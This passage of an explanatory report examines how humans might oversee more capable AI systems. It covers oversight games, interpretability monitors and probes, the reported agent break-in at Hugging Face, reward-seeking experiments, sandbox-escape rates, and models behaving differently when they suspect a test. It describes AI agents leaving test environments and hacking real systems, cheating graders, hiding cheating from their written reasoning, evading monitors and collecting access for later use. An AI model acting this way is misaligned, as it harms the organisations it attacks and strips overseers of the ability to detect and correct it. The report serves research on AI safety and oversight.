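Each model also has a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game is flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off if the model reaches perfect play. How steeply the rating rises can differ between Guards and Houdinis. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a killer among them, greater general ability helped Guards more. When Houdini had to hide a malicious feature in a program, greater ability helped Houdinis more, though mainly because more of their hidden features worked, not because the features were harder to spot.

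To see when a chain helps, suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. The table divides those 800 points into equal steps. A Guard is rated 400 points higher than an equally capable Houdini in the middle columns, and the same as Houdini in the last column.

| Number of steps | Chance that one step succeeds, with the advantage | Chance that every step succeeds, with the advantage | Chance that every step succeeds, without it |
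|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 percent | 9 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 25 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 4 | 76 percent | 33 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 10 | 86 percent | 23 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |

When overseers have the advantage, four steps are much better than one, but ten are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Adding steps without that advantage only makes things worse, so a chain can extend an existing advantage but can't create one.

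Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their four games, using the best number of steps for each. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10 percent in the hidden-code game and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

Debate has by far the highest success rate, partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. As the gap widens, the judge's success rate in this simple form of debate falls towards the 50 percent expected from guessing.

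These figures are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were only playing roles in games much simpler than real oversight. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, a system that had fooled its overseers would supervise the next one, and might approve a successor that shared its goals.

Even a good chain of oversight would need to keep working as developers built new systems. If each new generation had a 10 percent chance of ending human control, the chance that people were still in control would drop below half after seven generations.

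### Reading a model's internal activity

If an overseer judges a system only by what it writes or does, the system may be able to hide a goal that conflicts with the overseer's. Interpretability researchers try to read the calculations inside a model, which could reveal such a goal before the system acts on it.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which makes it easier for overseers to look for problems. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may reveal less as models become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

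Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. A full explanation could, in principle, have shown overseers everything a system was planning, whereas the newer tools help them look for particular warning signs.

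One of them translates internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The pair scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original numbers, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

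The training doesn't directly reward accuracy, and a description can help the second copy recover the numbers even if some details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Such checks may be harder to run on a superhuman AI scientist, which could use concepts that have no name in any human language. A translation might omit those concepts or replace them with familiar ones that only roughly fit.

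A simpler tool, called a probe, looks for one known pattern. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. It also describes probes that can detect reward hacking as it happens. A probe can't be persuaded, which makes it especially useful against a persuasive system. But it finds only what its designers trained it to find, and people still have to act on its warnings.

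Anthropic already uses monitors based on its interpretability tools in its products. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Relying on them heavily could also make them less reliable. If developers penalised a system during training whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the alarms might stop because the system no longer planned the forbidden action, or because it had learned to plan it in a form that the monitor couldn't recognise.

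## What today's models show

Nobody has built an AI system that surpasses every human at science and persuasion, so researchers can only test today's weaker models. They have found both alarming behaviour and large improvements. How far these results apply to a stronger system depends on why today's models behave as they do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed only days later. Sanders and Casar cite the incident in support of their bill. Some people see it as a sign of how capable agents behave, and others see it as a failure of ordinary security.

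OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contains evidence for both readings. Nobody told the agents to break in. They were trying to pass a test of hacking skill, and they rarely gave up, even on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. In earlier training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating in similar ways, which may have taught them to cheat more.

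Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

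But OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. Staff had also missed simpler warnings. One team noticed agents breaking the rules in late May, and Axios reports that employees looking into an alert on 27 June decided the test could continue.

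The two readings are compatible. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control were capability, propensity and opportunity. Poor security gave the agents an opportunity, but it doesn't explain why they took it. Better security would help with today's agents. But an expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) doubts that anyone can easily build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

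In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's first announcement was more public relations than apology. But the company's later account includes embarrassing details about missed warnings, and the incident delayed its research.

The incident is better evidence that overseers can notice a problem too late than that they can't stop an AI system. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked away the main model involved. The agents' aim was to pass a test, and they didn't seem to seek power for its own sake. Some of them did collect access that might be useful later, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

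### Learning to please the grader

Many of the agents had found the answer to their task days earlier. They kept going because they misunderstood how the grader would score them. A grader is the process, usually automated, that scores a model's work. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, those scores determine which behaviour becomes more frequent.

A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As with the agent that ran past the coin, its scores alone may not show which it has learned.

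To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some programming work.

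| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, where the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken it more often there. The gap in favour of the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

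Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to cheating, so it is different from reward hacking. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Its behaviour is exactly what the developers wanted, so they would have no reason to correct it.

The o3 result may not apply to all models. The versions tested lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3. It did not find the effect, but it was one person's project during a course, and the two models differ in many ways, so it is more a reason for caution than a refutation. The method can also miss reward-seeking. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it suspected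 a test and thought graders would reward this.

### Why some traits spread

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if attempts that show it score better than attempts that don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by researchers from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, turns this idea into a mathematical framework. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

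Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. If they are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward 1,000 times, but if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it can earn one only 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts either way. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that with enough kinds of task, this strategy can overtake the narrow tricks even if the model being trained hardly ever uses it at first.

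A system that surpassed everyone at scientific research would probably need very varied training, so the prediction is relevant to it. But sincerely trying to do what the developers want also works across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking scores better only where the grader makes mistakes, such as approving a false answer that sounds convincing. Graders would presumably make more of these mistakes when judging work that no human could have done.

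### Alignment tests

Tests have sometimes changed what companies do. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and raised its alignment standards, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of those standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

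The decision shows that a company can find a problem before release and give up a product because of it. It also shows that newer models don't necessarily behave better. But a test can lead to such a decision only if the model behaves badly during the test.

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's safety reports, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

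A rate of 3.1 percent is low for one scenario but not for a system that runs all day. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation in 50 runs would be about 79 percent. The rate in ordinary use should be lower because the scenarios were unusually tempting, but it could be higher if the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

### When a model suspects a test

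AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of the cases AISI tested, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

A model might suspect a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and break the rules in three. If its suspicions make no difference, it will probably break the rules about 3 percent of the time in similar real situations. But if all three violations came from the four scenarios it took to be real, that rate could be 75 percent. The overall test result would be 3 percent in both cases. These are invented extremes, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is near the second one. To narrow the range, testers need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

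Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of being tested affected an actual choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company found this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

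A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added sentence cut cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards), but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

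Models don't always behave better when they suspect a scenario is artificial. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which the company's Gemini model behaved worse when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. Mythos 5 may have made a related mistake during AISI's tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

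Bad behaviour in a test is still a concern even if the model concluded that nothing was real, because it can wrongly reach the same conclusion outside a test. Awareness of being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because a model that behaves well only when observed would produce the same good results.

### Extrapolating to stronger systems

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model AISI examined tried to cheat on some hacking tests, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. Researchers therefore have no steady trend to extend to stronger systems. AISI concluded that training methods matter a great deal, so a stronger system's behaviour would depend on how people trained it as well as on how capable it was.

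That leaves room for optimism. The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent suggests that developers can train away at least some misbehaviour once they know about it. Even during the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". Nobody had told those agents to refuse, so their training must have given them some restraint. Other agents had less restraint. One had doubts about harming real systems but forgot them when another agent told it to go ahead.

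Training might also teach models to hide misbehaviour, because it can penalise only what graders notice. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and, when asked about it, described their actions as wrong less than half the time. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions, but also had more control over what appeared in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors. Its better behaviour may be genuine, but outsiders have become less able to check.

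To hide a goal throughout training, a model would need to understand how training might change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned about this without being prompted. It sometimes avoided a bad action because training might reinforce it and make similar actions more likely later. The model appeared to be protecting the goals its developers intended, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those.

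Good behaviour is also hard to extrapolate, because it may depend on people being able to check it. A reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well as long as the grader can recognise good work and its scores still matter. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pleases graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once the graders lose their influence over it. Today's models can't learn much about operating without overseers, because they have never been in a position to escape them for good.

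In some ways, people are already becoming less able to check AI models' behavior. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers can still judge a model's behaviour because they usually know what good behaviour would look like. They can see that an agent used a password it shouldn't have, or that a program doesn't match the model's description of it. If a system's research were beyond every human, its developers might see fewer violations because the system had become more trustworthy or because they could no longer recognise the violations. They could not tell which from the number alone.
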